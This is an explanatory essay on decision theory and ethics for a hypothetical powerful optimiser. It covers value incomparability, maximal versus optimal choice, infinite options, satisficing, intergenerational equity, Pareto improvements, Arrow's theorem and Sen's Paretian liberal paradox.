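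A defender of incomparability could reply that a good career can always be ranked against one that isn't good. But law and music have the same mixture of advantages on either side of that line, so it would be strange if careers became comparable just by falling on opposite sides of it. The same argument applies to the lines between good and very good careers, and between very good and extremely good ones. The defender would have to make an exception for each line, and together these exceptions would leave very little incomparability.

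Dorr and colleagues also explain why incomparability seems plausible. Someone might say that George Costanza, a character in the sitcom *Seinfeld*, is not bald but not not bald either. We understand this to mean that he is a borderline case, and don't treat it as a discovery about logic. Similarly, someone who denies that the first of two comedians is funnier, that the second is funnier, and that they are equally funny may mean that none of the three is definitely true. Philosophers who argue for incomparability often write in this cautious way, saying that there is "no answer" or that the matter is "perhaps not clear".

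The small-improvement argument can also seem pedantic when we apply it to ordinary claims of equality. If the chair of a hiring committee says two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be silly to ask whether teaching one more class would have put one of them ahead. One explanation is that she is using "equally good" roughly, as we do with "three o'clock". We may likewise accept that neither career is better in this rough sense, then switch to a more exact sense when someone mentions ten dollars.

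Chang thinks that hard comparisons differ from borderline cases. If it is unclear whether a man is bald, we can settle the matter arbitrarily, and people who settle it differently don't really disagree. When two careers are hard to compare, we still want to know how to settle the question. Dorr and colleagues reply that we also want to know how to settle whether a career is good, even though few philosophers deny that "good career" is vague. They think it is no more incredible that there is one correct way to weigh pay against meaning than that a single cent can make the difference between a good career and one that is not good.

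### Replies

Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, answer the arguments from Strong Monotonicity. One way to resist the principle is to suppose that a good career is one better than some standard. A career could then fail to be good because it is worse than the standard, equal to it or incomparable with it. If a career that combines a great discovery with the loss of every friendship is incomparable with the standard, it is not good. A modest career slightly better than the standard is good, but it need not be better than the first career. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* similarly argues that an option with a positive and a negative feature may be neither positive, negative nor even fairly neutral overall.

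This reply preserves the weaker principle that anything at least as good as a good thing is also good, and it avoids special exceptions at the line between good careers and the rest. But its supporters have to explain why "any good career is better than any career that isn't good" sounds true when it is false. They could say that we usually think of careers that fall short of the standard and forget those incomparable with it. Dorr and colleagues doubt explanations of this kind, because people do not normally mistake what is usually true for what logically follows. Most food is not pecan pie, for example, but nobody thinks that "this is food" implies "this is not a pecan pie".

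Critics can also challenge Comparability because of what else would follow from it. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl use it to argue for further controversial conclusions, including that everyone has complete preferences. If so, a person who cannot say whether she would rather lose the pyramids or the giant panda already prefers one loss to the other or is exactly indifferent between them. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl acknowledge that readers who find such conclusions unbelievable may treat them as reasons to reject Comparability.

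Another reply is that the relation we care about need not be the one expressed by the English word "better". Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz suggest replacing it with a relation on which x is better than y if we are required to prefer x. Where we may reasonably prefer either, neither is better, so this relation can have gaps even if the English one has none. Dorr and colleagues do not object to new technical terms, but point out that the questions people asked with the old word would remain unanswered. For the optimiser, though, the new relation may matter more. If people may reasonably prefer either law or music, an agent that always chose law for them would need a justification beyond the grammar of "better".

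### Gaps near the top

Even if Comparability is true, it ranks a cure against a symphony only if both are good in the same sense. Dorr and colleagues require a word to keep the same meaning throughout a comparison. A seminar is neither longer nor shorter than Fifth Avenue, because "long" means one thing for seminars and another for streets. They think that, similarly, a cup of coffee and the latest *Star Wars* film may not be comparable, because there may be no single sense of "good" in which we can assess both. The dispute about simple goodness was over whether any sense of "good" is general enough to cover both a cure and a symphony.

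Comparability also does not cover being better in every respect. Suppose Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* is more edifying than *The Lord of the Rings* but less entertaining. Neither book is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. Dorr and colleagues accept this, but say their principle does not apply because "more edifying and entertaining" joins two comparisons. An optimiser that must improve everything also makes many comparisons at once, so it would leave some pairs of outcomes unranked even if "better overall" ranked every pair.

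There could therefore be many basic values and still be a single scale of improvement, if a correct rate of exchange or order of priority among those values ranked every outcome. But neither the plurality of values nor the arguments for Comparability establish what that rate or order is. Those arguments support only the claim that some complete ranking is correct, and it may be vague which one.

How much this matters depends on where the unsettled comparisons fall. According to *Optimization and Beyond* (2024), if no option in a finite set is best, the ranking must contain either a cycle or a gap. A gap between two poor options does no harm if a third is better than both. A powerful optimiser could reject many poor options without weighing one value against another, by ruling out every outcome that another beats in one dimension and at least matches in all the others. Unless one outcome is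 best in every dimension, the different outcomes that remain all involve trade-offs, because each beats any other in some dimension and loses to it in another. Near the top of its ranking, the optimiser would therefore have to compare outcomes as we compare law and music, and more power would not settle how much weight to give each value.

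## Choosing when no option is best

An agent may have to act even though none of its options is best. The leading options may be unranked against each other, as careers in law and music may be. Or all the options may be ranked, but each may have a better one above it. An optimiser picks whatever ranks highest, so it has nothing to pick in either situation. But people with two good job offers usually accept one even if they can't rank them, which suggests that there are reasonable ways to choose without a best option.

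### Ashraf's choice

The economist Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, imagines an opponent of terrorism called Ashraf. Terrorists have threatened to destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and also to kill a thousand people somewhere else. Ashraf and his colleagues can prevent only one of these attacks. Suppose he thinks as hard as anyone could and concludes that neither saving the city nor saving the people is at least as good as the other. Sen thinks careful reasoning can end this way. Ashraf can still be sure of other comparisons, for instance that it would be better to lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria.

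Sen's advice to Ashraf depends on the difference between optimal and maximal options. Let A be the set of available options, and let y ≻ x mean that y is better than x.

- Optimal: x is optimal in A if x ≽ y for every y in A.
- Maximal: x is maximal in A if no y in A is such that y ≻ x.

Every optimal option is also maximal. If the ranking is complete, every maximal option is also optimal, because an option that nothing beats must then be at least as good as all the others. Ashraf's ranking is incomplete, so saving the city and saving the people are both maximal and neither is optimal. Doing nothing is not maximal, because either rescue would be better. The rule "choose a maximal option" therefore requires Ashraf to prevent one of the attacks but lets him choose which.

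A maximal option is much easier to find than an optimal one. Bradley (2015) states in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that every non-empty subset of a finite set of options has a maximal member if and only if "better" contains no cycles. If there are no cycles and we keep moving from one option to a better one, we never return to an option we have left. Since there are finitely many options, we eventually reach one that no other option beats. But the options in a cycle, like the stamp collector's, form a set with no maximal member, because each is worse than another in the set.

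Suppose Ashraf could save one more person. Let x be saving Nineveh, y saving the thousand people, and y+ saving the same thousand and one more. Then y+ is better than y. But one extra life does not seem to settle the comparison with Nineveh, just as ten dollars did not settle the one between law and the clarinet. So x may be unranked against both y and y+. This creates no cycle, because y+ and y are the only ranked pair. If all three options are available, x and y+ are maximal and y is not. If only x and y are available, both are maximal.

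Adding y+ thus rules out y but not x. This violates a condition that some choice theorists impose: if two options are both acceptable in a small set, then in a larger set that contains it, either both are acceptable or neither is. The condition makes sense if the two options are equally good, since anything better than one is then better than the other. Bradley thinks it should fail when they are unranked, because a new option can be better than one without being better than the other.

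### Is it enough that nothing is better?

Sen holds that once we have found a maximal option, our reasoning about what to choose can be complete. He supports this with the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starved between two haystacks because it could not decide which to eat. The haystacks are usually described as equally good, but Sen supposes that one was probably better and the donkey could not work out which. Either haystack was better than starving, so the donkey had good reason to eat one of them, even though it had no reason to prefer either.

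The donkey might have closed the gap in its ranking with more time, whereas Ashraf's gap remains after he has finished judging. Sen thinks maximal choice is reasonable in both situations. He had already stressed in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging. Telling them to think more or collect more evidence does not tell them what to do now.

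*Optimization and Beyond* disputes this, arguing that if the donkey had considered how bad starving would be, it would have ranked the haystacks equally and so would have had a best option. This seems wrong. Starving is worse than eating from either haystack, but that doesn't determine how the haystacks compare with each other. If they were equally good, adding a handful of hay to one would make it better than the other, but a donkey that could not compare them before might well still be unable to compare them after the hay was added.

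The paper also recommends further inquiry when more information might make it possible to rank the options. Its example is a doctor during the COVID-19 pandemic who cannot rank prescribing chloroquine against not prescribing it, because trials are inconclusive and the drug can cause dangerous heart problems. Further inquiry is good advice for the medical profession, but a doctor with a sick patient has to decide today, and waiting for more trial results means not prescribing the drug for now.

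A more troubling example is Sophie's choice. Sophie is a prisoner in a Nazi concentration camp, and a guard makes her choose which of her two children will live. Neither option is better than the other, so both are maximal, and on Sen's view she would be justified in choosing either. *Optimization and Beyond* rejects this conclusion because it defines a hard choice as one in which no option is justified, and Sophie's choice seems as hard as any could be.

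The paper also gives a more general argument that Sen's view implies there are no hard choices in the paper's sense, at least among finitely many options. Suppose a doctor has good reason to diagnose tuberculosis, and a nurse then suggests COVID-19. If the doctor can decide between those two diagnoses, the suggestion should not leave her without any justified diagnosis. In general, a new option should not make a choice hard if the agent can justify a choice between it and whatever she would have picked before. On Sen's view she always can, because two options cannot form a cycle, so one of them is always maximal. Starting with two options and adding others one at a time therefore never produces a hard choice.

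Sen's supporters can accept this conclusion. Sophie's choice is terrible because she will lose a child whichever one she saves, but she can still be justified in saving either. In William Styron's novel, the source of the example, the guard will take both children if she refuses to choose. Refusing is not maximal, because saving either child would be better, and this explains why she should not refuse. A theory on which nothing she can do is justified has trouble explaining that.

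### Swapping one's way to something worse

A sequence of maximal choices can go badly even when each one seems reasonable. Suppose the terrorists are holding 1,001 hostages, and Ashraf sets out with his team to rescue them (y+). On the way, he can divert the team to Nineveh (x). Neither option is better, so he diverts. During the drive, the terrorists kill one hostage. Ashraf can now carry on to Nineveh or turn back and save the remaining thousand (y). Again neither option is better, so he turns back.

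At each point Ashraf chose a maximal option from those still available, yet he ended up with y when he could have had y+. If he had never changed course, the terrorists would still have destroyed Nineveh, but all the hostages would have lived.

The stamp collector traded in a circle because she preferred each new stamp to the last. Ashraf was free to change course but did not have to. A person who rarely changes her mind might never suffer a loss like his, but an optimiser that picked at random among maximal options would suffer it regularly. If it tossed a coin at both of Ashraf's choices, it would end up with y one time in four, and an agent that makes millions of choices may face many sequences like this one.

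Looking ahead does not always help. If Ashraf knew that he would turn back, he could see that diverting the team meant choosing y over y+, and he would not do it. But he may not know whether he will turn back or carry on to Nineveh, because he could reasonably do either when the time comes. If he would carry on, there is nothing wrong with diverting.

One remedy is to choose a whole plan at the start and keep to it, even if one would otherwise have chosen differently later. Decision theorists call this resolute choice. Ashraf could plan to rescue the hostages, to go to Nineveh and stay, or to go to Nineveh and turn back. The last plan leads to y and the first to y+, so no maximal plan includes turning back. However, Ashraf could only have made these plans if he had foreseen that the terrorists would kill a hostage. He would also have to keep to his plan when nothing about the options in front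 of him favoured doing so.

Another remedy, which requires memory but no foresight, is never to choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. Ashraf turned down y+, so he may not settle for y and has to carry on to Nineveh. But suppose a colleague takes command just before the team could turn back. She has turned nothing down, so the rule lets her rescue the hostages, although she has the same values as Ashraf and faces the same two options. If Ashraf stays in command, he must let a thousand people die because he could earlier have saved a thousand and one. The rule also gradually fills gaps in the agent's ranking. Once Ashraf has given up y+ for x, he must always treat x as better than y, but if his options had come up in a different order, he might have had to treat y as better than x.

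Ashraf could instead fill the gaps in his ranking before he starts. If he decided that saving Nineveh was exactly as good as saving 500 people, he would rescue the hostages and never be tempted to divert. Anyone can complete a consistent ranking of finitely many options in this way. But Ashraf's choice would then depend on a number for which he has no good argument, and someone who chose 5,000 instead would divert to Nineveh and be no more mistaken.

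Treating every unranked pair as equal would not help. Nineveh would then be exactly as good as saving a thousand people and as saving a thousand and one, although saving a thousand and one is better, and Ashraf could go round the same cycle as before. Sen has suggested treating maximal options as if they were optimal. This works for a single choice but does not stop a series of choices from ending badly.

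Bradley proposes a stricter rule for single choices, under which we also reject any option that is only as good as one already rejected. In his example, a teacher has only rough scores for three students. Ann is clearly better than Bob at maths and about level with him in English, so she ranks above him. Bob and Carol rank equally, because each is clearly better at one subject. Ann and Carol are too close in both subjects for the teacher to rank them. Ann and Carol are both maximal, but under Bradley's rule the teacher rejects Bob because Ann is better, then rejects Carol because she is only as good as Bob, which leaves Ann. The rule makes no difference to Ashraf, because no two of his options are equally good.

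It is also unclear how much a loss like Ashraf's proves. *Optimization and Beyond* argues that even someone who always takes a best option can lose in this way. Suppose a customer prefers coffee to tea but is indifferent between juice and either of them. She pays a dollar to swap her tea for coffee, accepts 25 cents to swap the coffee for juice, and accepts another 25 cents to swap the juice for tea. She now has the tea she started with and is 50 cents poorer. The paper concludes that being open to such losses does not make a person irrational. A critic might answer that her indifference is irrational because it is not transitive. But the example shows that gaps in a ranking are not the only source of such losses. They can arise whenever one option is better than another but neither is better than a third.

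### Wine that keeps improving

With finitely many options and no cycles, an agent can always find a maximal option, but with infinitely many it may not. In *How Do You Maximize Expectation Value?* (1983), the philosopher John Pollock imagined a wine that gets better every day it is left unopened, and an owner who will live for ever. Whenever she opens the bottle, she would have done better to wait one more day. But if she never opens it, she gets no wine, which is the worst result.

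All the options here are ranked, and the ranking has no cycles. Opening the bottle on day 1,001 is better than opening it on day 1,000, and never opening it is worst. But since there is always a better day, no option is maximal, let alone optimal. If the owner refuses to open the bottle for as long as a better day is available, she will never open it and will end up with the worst option.

Quality can have an upper limit without there being a best option. Suppose the quality of the wine on day n is 100 × (1 − 1/n). It is 50 on day 2, 90 on day 10 and 99 on day 100, and it keeps getting closer to 100 without ever reaching it. There would be a best day only if the wine reached its limit on some day. But the limit does reduce how much the owner can lose by not waiting longer. From day 100 onwards, she can never gain more than one point by waiting. If quality were instead equal to n, then whenever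 she opened the bottle, she could have had wine a thousand times as good by waiting longer.

Greater power can create this problem. An owner who knew she would die in thirty years would do best to open the bottle on her last day, but an immortal owner has no last day. If an optimiser's options improve without end, the instruction to choose the best one is contradictory, like an instruction to name the largest whole number. Such a choice has no perfect solution even in the weaker sense of a best attainable one.

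### A creator with no best world to make

Theologians and philosophers have debated this problem in the case of God choosing which world to create. In his *Theodicy* (1710), the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz held that a perfectly wise and good God would create the best of all possible worlds. He argued that if there had been no best world, God would have had no sufficient reason to create one rather than another, and so would have created none. Since God did create a world, Leibniz concluded that there is a best one and that we live in it.

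This argument convinces only those who already accept that God exists and never acts without a sufficient reason. Many philosophers also doubt that there could be a best world, because it seems possible to improve any world, perhaps by adding one more happy creature. A creator would then be in the same position as the owner of the wine.

The American philosopher William Rowe argued that if every world a creator could make is worse than another it could make, no perfect being created our world. He relied on the principle that if a being creates a world when it could have created a better one, there could be a better being. So whichever world the creator made, there could be a being better than that creator. No being could be better than a perfect one, so the creator would not be perfect.

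Daniel and Frances Howard-Snyder replied in *How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World* (1994). They imagine a creator called Jove, who sets aside the worlds that are not good enough to create and uses a randomising device to choose among the rest, which picks world 777. Another creator, Juno, does the same and gets world 999. Juno's world is better, but she does not seem to be a better being than Jove, only a luckier one. If so, Rowe's principle is false. A third creator might refuse to make world 777 because world 888 is better. But the same reasoning would rule out every world, so anyone who followed it consistently would create nothing.

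Rowe answered that Jove and Juno seem equally good because they have the same standard for which worlds are good enough. A creator with a higher standard, who would not settle for a world like Jove's, would be better than both. Since there is always a higher standard, there could be a better creator than any we describe. If Rowe is right, the random device does not help Jove, because he had to decide which worlds it could select.

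Rowe's complaint is that the creator did less well than it could have. This differs from blaming the creator for failing to do the best, which seems unfair when no option is best. But whatever the creator did, even if it created nothing, it could have done better. If that is a fault, no choice could avoid it, so it gives the creator no reason to make one world rather than another.

Choosing a less good option when none is best might still count against the creator's perfection. Perhaps a perfect being would never do less well than it could, so no perfect being could face this choice. The Howard-Snyders deny that an unavoidable shortfall reflects badly on whoever falls short, and this seems to be their main disagreement with Rowe. An optimiser's designer could leave the question of perfection open, but she would still need to give the optimiser a rule for when to stop, because "choose the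 best" does not provide one.

### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for how people with limited time and reasoning power stop searching once they find an option that is good enough. *Optimization and Beyond* explains that Simon was describing how people behave. The philosopher Michael Slote went further and argued that it can be rational to choose what is good enough even when one could do better.

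Slote's claim is controversial when there is a best option. If a hotel guest can have either of two rooms at the same price and agrees that one is better, it is odd for her to take the worse one because it is good enough. But the wine's owner would face the same criticism whichever day she chose, because a later day would always be better. Satisficing is therefore easier to defend when improvement has no end.

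A "good enough" threshold is easiest to defend when quality has an upper limit. If quality can approach 100 but never reach it, the owner can settle for 99 and open the bottle on day 100, knowing that waiting longer would gain her less than one point. If quality has no limit, she has no similar argument for any threshold. A threshold of 2,000 would get her better wine than a threshold of 1,000, and 3,000 would get her better wine still. She could always improve on her threshold, just as she could always improve on her choice of day. Rowe argued that Jove would face a similar problem in choosing a standard for worlds.

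*Optimization and Beyond* likewise objects that every threshold is arbitrary. It also suggests that a satisficer is really an optimiser who ranks options by whether they are good enough. On that ranking, all the days after the wine reaches the threshold are equally good, so all of them are optimal. But the later wine is still better, and someone had to decide to ignore the difference.

An arbitrary threshold can still be a good one. An owner who opens her bottle on day 1,000 for no particular reason will drink excellent wine, but she would never drink any if she waited until she could justify a particular day. An agent can therefore use "good enough" as a rule for stopping, but someone has to choose the stopping point, and another person could have chosen a later one without making a mistake.

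### Futures without a last generation

An agent that cares about the distant future may also have to rank policies whose effects never end. Economists represent each possible future as an infinite stream, an endless list of how well off each generation is. Ranking these streams by their totals does not work. If every generation gets 1 in one stream and 2 in another, both totals are infinite, although the second is obviously better.

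Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, starts from a utilitarian ideal of equal regard for everyone, whenever they live. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, for example, held that the time at which a person exists cannot affect the value of his happiness. For a ranking of streams, this ideal leads to two requirements:

- Pareto: a stream is better than another if it gives at least one generation more and no generation less.
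- Finite anonymity: two streams are equally good if one becomes the other when finitely many generations exchange places.

If there were finitely many generations, a ranking by total welfare would meet both requirements and be complete and transitive. With infinitely many generations, each of the familiar formulas lacks at least one of these properties. Economists often discount the future, which means giving each generation less weight than the one before. This produces a complete ranking but violates anonymity. If each generation counts for 90 per cent as much as the previous one, a benefit to the fiftieth generation counts for less than one per cent of the same benefit to the first.

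The overtaking rule treats generations equally by comparing running totals. It ranks one stream above another if the first stream's total eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. But it does not rank some pairs, such as 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …. The first is ahead by 1 after every odd-numbered generation and level after every even-numbered one, so neither stays ahead.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that there are complete and transitive rankings that meet both requirements. In Zame's summary, the proof starts with an incomplete ranking. One stream beats another if, after finitely many of its generations exchange places, it is at least as good for every generation and better for at least one. This ranking has many gaps but no cycles. A theorem Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930 then guarantees that all the gaps can be filled while keeping every comparison already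 made.

Ashraf could fill the gaps in a ranking of a few options himself. He would pick an unranked pair, decide which was better, add whatever followed from transitivity, and go on to the next pair. He could not do this for all infinite streams, even with endless time, because there are too many pairs to put in a list. A rule that decided every pair at once would solve the problem, but the proof does not supply one. It uses the axiom of choice, the principle in set theory that, for any collection of non-empty sets, there is a way to select one member from each.

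Bertrand Russell explained what is unusual about this axiom with shoes and socks. Someone with infinitely many pairs of shoes can select one from each pair by the rule "take the left shoe". No such rule exists for infinitely many pairs of identical socks. The axiom guarantees that a selection exists, but doesn't specify which sock it includes from any pair. Svensson's proof similarly guarantees that a ranking exists, but doesn't specify how it ranks the two alternating streams.

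### A ranking that nobody can write down

Zame showed that no other proof could avoid this problem with Svensson's. Any ranking that meets the requirements is too irregular to have consistent probabilities for how it ranks randomly chosen streams. In the simplest version of the argument, a fair coin decides whether each generation gets 0 or 1. The argument then assumes that the ranking does have consistent probabilities, in order to derive a contradiction.

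1. The ranking takes no account of exchanges among finitely many generations. By a standard theorem of probability, the chance that one random stream is better than another must then be either 0 or 1.
2. Each of the two streams has the same chance of being the better one. They cannot both be certain to be better, so both chances are 0, and two random streams are almost certainly equally good.
3. There must therefore be some stream s that is exactly as good as almost every other stream.
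4. Now change the first generation's welfare in every stream, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. By the Pareto requirement, each stream becomes better or worse than it was. A stream that was exactly as good as s no longer is.
5. But reversing one toss of a fair coin does not change any probabilities, so almost all the changed streams must also be exactly as good as s. This contradicts the previous step.

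In 1970 the mathematician Robert Solovay showed, given an assumption about very large infinite sets, that nobody can prove from the standard axioms that any explicitly defined set is irregular in this way. By Zame's argument, anyone who proved from those axioms that an explicitly defined ranking of streams was complete and transitive and met both requirements would also have proved that an explicitly defined set was irregular. So some formula may still describe a suitable ranking, but nobody could prove from the standard axioms that it does.

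Lauwers (2010), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion with a different proof. He showed that if a suitable ranking exists, so does a non-Ramsey set. This is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and others outside it. It is another object that mathematicians cannot construct without the axiom of choice. Lauwers concludes that any ranking that meets the Pareto and anonymity requirements is either incomplete or has no explicit description.

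Greinecker and Nielsen prove in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* that some suitable rankings put one stream above the other in almost every pair. Their paper corrects Zame's paper of the same title, which also claimed that a suitable ranking would have to treat almost all pairs as equally good, making it nearly useless. Zame's other results survive because he needed this claim only for rankings with consistent probabilities, and it does hold for those. We still have no way to state how a ranking that settles almost every comparison would settle them.

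An optimiser told to "use one of Svensson's rankings" could not begin, however powerful it was, because there are many such rankings and the instruction does not specify which one to use. Some place 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, … and others place it below. Perfect chess is different because the rules already determine the best moves, and a computer with enough time could find them.

In practice, an optimiser would never need to rank every possible stream. If it compared a few policies at a time, it could start with an incomplete rule, such as overtaking, and fill the gaps as they came up. But the rule would not determine how to fill them, so the optimiser's designer would have to decide or let it choose arbitrarily. The optimiser would also have to remember how it had filled each gap and stay consistent. Otherwise, it could swap one future for a second that the rule didn't rank against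 the first, then swap the second for a third that was worse than the first, as Ashraf did with his hostages.

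## Benefiting everyone at once

Futures are hard to rank when the generations are endless, but an optimiser might have to consider only a fixed, finite set of people. Suppose it also knows how well each person's life would go under every option. Requiring that whatever it does benefits everyone may then seem modest.

### An agent that harms nobody

On the strictest reading, the agent may make only Pareto improvements, which help someone and harm nobody. Such an agent involves no contradiction. It cannot trade in a circle, as the stamp collector does, because after any series of changes somebody is better off than at the start and nobody is worse off. If there are finitely many options, it eventually reaches a state where no Pareto improvement is possible, which economists call Pareto efficient.

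There can be many efficient states, and the starting point affects which one the agent reaches, as it did for Ana and Ben. If one man owns all the land in a valley while his neighbours go hungry, and every transfer would make him worse off, the agent does nothing. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) points out that the Pareto test does not take distribution into account, because we cannot address distribution without considering conflicts of interest. Economists adopted the test from the 1940s onwards because they had come to doubt that anyone could compare one person's gains with another's.

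The agent could do more if it compensated people for their losses. A new railway harms people whose houses stand in its way, but if the railway creates enough wealth, the agent can give them better houses and still leave the passengers better off. However, compensation protects whatever people had at the start, including things they should never have had. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, the government paid slave owners £20 million and the enslaved people nothing. An agent limited to Pareto improvements would have freed nobody until it found a way to cover everyone's losses, including the taxpayers'.

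The agent also needs a baseline for judging whether someone is worse off. Suppose a flood will destroy Ben's house unless the agent diverts the water onto Ana's field. Compared with today, both options leave someone worse off, so the agent may neither divert the water nor leave it alone. If the baseline is instead what would happen without the agent, it must let the flood destroy the house, even if the field is worth very little.

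### Conflicts that abundance would not end

A powerful optimiser could remove many conflicts by producing more of what is scarce. If two patients need the same drug and there is only one dose, it could make another. But some desires conflict because of their content. If Ana and Ben each want to be the best chess player in town, better coaching could make them both better players, but it could not put each above the other.

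The agent may still be able to benefit both. Suppose Ana's income is a, Ben's is b, and each of them minds the other's success to a degree k:

- Ana's welfare = a − k × b
- Ben's welfare = b − k × a

If k is ½ and both incomes rise by 10, each person gains 5, half of what they would gain without rivalry. A change can therefore benefit everyone despite a good deal of envy, although nobody gets everything they want. If k is 1, each cares only about the gap between their incomes, so any change that benefits one harms the other.

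Malice produces a similar conflict. The LessWrong post *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* criticises a plan for an AI that would do what humanity would want after ideal reflection. A commenter suggests an example with five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. The agent can bake enough cake for everyone, but if the sadist wants to spank someone who does not want it, satisfying him harms the victim.

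Whether the agent can benefit everyone depends on what makes a life go well. If only experiences matter, it could give the sadist a lifelike robot and let Ana and Ben each believe that they had won. If people's lives go better when their desires are really fulfilled, these tricks don't benefit them. On another view, fulfilling a cruel desire is no benefit at all, so the agent would not deprive the sadist of anything good for him by refusing. To benefit everyone, the agent has to know which of these views is right.

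### Arrow's theorem

When every change costs someone, the agent needs a rule for ranking options that help some people and harm others. It might take a vote. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each rank three projects for their town, from best to worst:

- Ana: hospital, school, park
- Ben: school, park, hospital
- Cara: park, hospital, school

Ana and Cara prefer the hospital to the school, Ana and Ben prefer the school to the park, and Ben and Cara prefer the park to the hospital. Whichever project the agent builds, a majority would prefer another. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter ranks the projects consistently. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

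The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in the early 1950s whether any other rule would do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a social one:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, which may include ties.
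- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, then x ranks above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preference for one option over another always prevails, whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how x ranks against y depends only on how each person ranks x against y, and not on where they place other options.

Arrow proved that if there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions.

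The rankings of the three projects show how the conditions lead to a dictator. Suppose a rule meets the other four conditions and always follows Ana and Ben when they agree, whatever Cara thinks.

1. Ana and Ben both prefer the school to the park, so the school ranks above the park.
2. If the hospital also ranks above the park, Ana has got her way against both of the others, who prefer the park to the hospital.
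3. If the hospital does not rank above the park, then by transitivity the school ranks above the hospital. In that case Ben has got his way against both of the others.
4. Either way, one person has prevailed alone. By independence, that person will prevail whenever the three divide in the same way over those two projects, and further steps of the same kind extend this to every pair.

If Ana and Ben did not always get their way together, a similar argument would show that Cara is the dictator. In a larger group, we can keep dividing whichever set of people always gets its way until only one person is left.

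A rule of this kind uses very little information. It ignores whether Ana urgently needs a hospital while the other two would hardly notice the difference. It cannot even treat a low position in someone's list as a sign of strong dislike, because that would violate independence. Arrow deliberately excluded strengths of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, or satisfaction, to another's. The economist Lionel Robbins had already written, in a passage that Sen quotes, that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind".

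The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with considering only preferences through the example of Peter, who is very rich, and Paul, who is very poor. Paul wants some of Peter's money, and Peter wants to keep it. If their fortunes were reversed, Paul would still want more and Peter would still object. A rule based only on preferences must therefore treat taking from the rich to give to the poor exactly like taking from the poor to give to the rich. Arrow's conditions are slightly less restrictive, because independence allows the rule to use facts other than preferences, such as who is poor.

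Sen proved in 1970 that measuring how strongly each person prefers something would not be enough, because the agent would still lack a common scale for different people's preferences. According to the Nobel Prize's *Press release* on Sen's award, whether a consistent and non-dictatorial rule exists depends on what we assume about comparisons between people. The agent can rank options by total welfare if we can compare how much each person gains or loses, or by the welfare of whoever is worst off if we can compare how well off people are.

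Arrow's theorem is therefore no obstacle to an optimiser that can measure how well each life would go on a common scale. But such a scale may not exist. A review of Sen's book *Rationality and Freedom* in The New York Review of Books expresses doubt that we could even begin to compare the happiness you get from winning a chess game with the happiness your child gets from an ice cream.

An agent that has only people's rankings may still get a clear answer from majority voting if their preferences happen to follow a certain pattern. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, three bears are choosing the temperature of their porridge. Papa likes it hot, Mama likes it cold, and Baby likes it warm but would take hot over cold. Each bear has a favourite point on one scale and likes porridge less the further it is from that point. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number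 of voters have preferences like this, majority voting never runs in a circle, and the winner is the favourite of the voter in the middle. Here that is Baby, so the bears get warm porridge. But this is a compromise, and if the porridge is already hot, cooling it makes Papa worse off by his own ranking.

The agent could also ask people to grade each option as "good", "acceptable" or "terrible". Ranking options by their middle grade meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. Late in his life, Arrow accepted that his framework had left this possibility out. However, the method works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good", so it brings back some comparison between people.

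### Two readers and one book

A consistent rule can still conflict with personal freedom. Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) begins with the complaint that majority decisions are illiberal. If you want pink walls, Sen writes, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer them white. He then shows that the Pareto condition can be illiberal too.

His example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, whom later writers call Prude and Lewd.

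| Option | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| a: only Prude reads it | second | first |
| b: only Lewd reads it | third | second |
| c: nobody reads it | first | third |

Prude would like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes the explanation that Lewd ranks the options as he does because he wants to corrupt Prude more than he wants to enjoy the book himself.

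Suppose each man may decide whether he himself reads. The options c and a differ only in whether Prude reads, and he prefers not to, so c ranks above a. The options b and c differ only in whether Lewd reads, and he prefers to, so b ranks above c. But both men prefer a to b, so by the Pareto condition a ranks above b. The social ranking, as Econlib also sets it out, is then a cycle:

c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ c

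The conflict remains even if the optimiser knows how strongly the two men feel, because their right to decide what they read does not depend on the strength of anyone's feelings. An optimiser that maximised total satisfaction might well choose outcome a, but it would then make Prude read a book that he would not read if the choice were his.

Prude could sign a contract with Lewd promising to read the book. This would get them the result they both prefer to b without violating anyone's rights, since each may bargain with his own. But once Prude had the book at home, he would rather not read it, so somebody would have to supervise him. Another answer is to apply the Pareto condition only to the choice of general rules about rights, and then let people do as they like within those rules. Prude and Lewd might both want to live under a code that lets adults choose their own reading, even though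 it sometimes leads to a result that neither of them likes best.

A more common liberal answer is that preferences about other people's reading should not count. Neither man would then have any say over what the other reads, and Lewd would read the book. The review in The New York Review of Books applies the same idea to racists who do not want black teachers in their children's schools. It adds that after thirty years of discussion nobody had found a principled test, rather than a list of objectionable preferences, for deciding which preferences to exclude.

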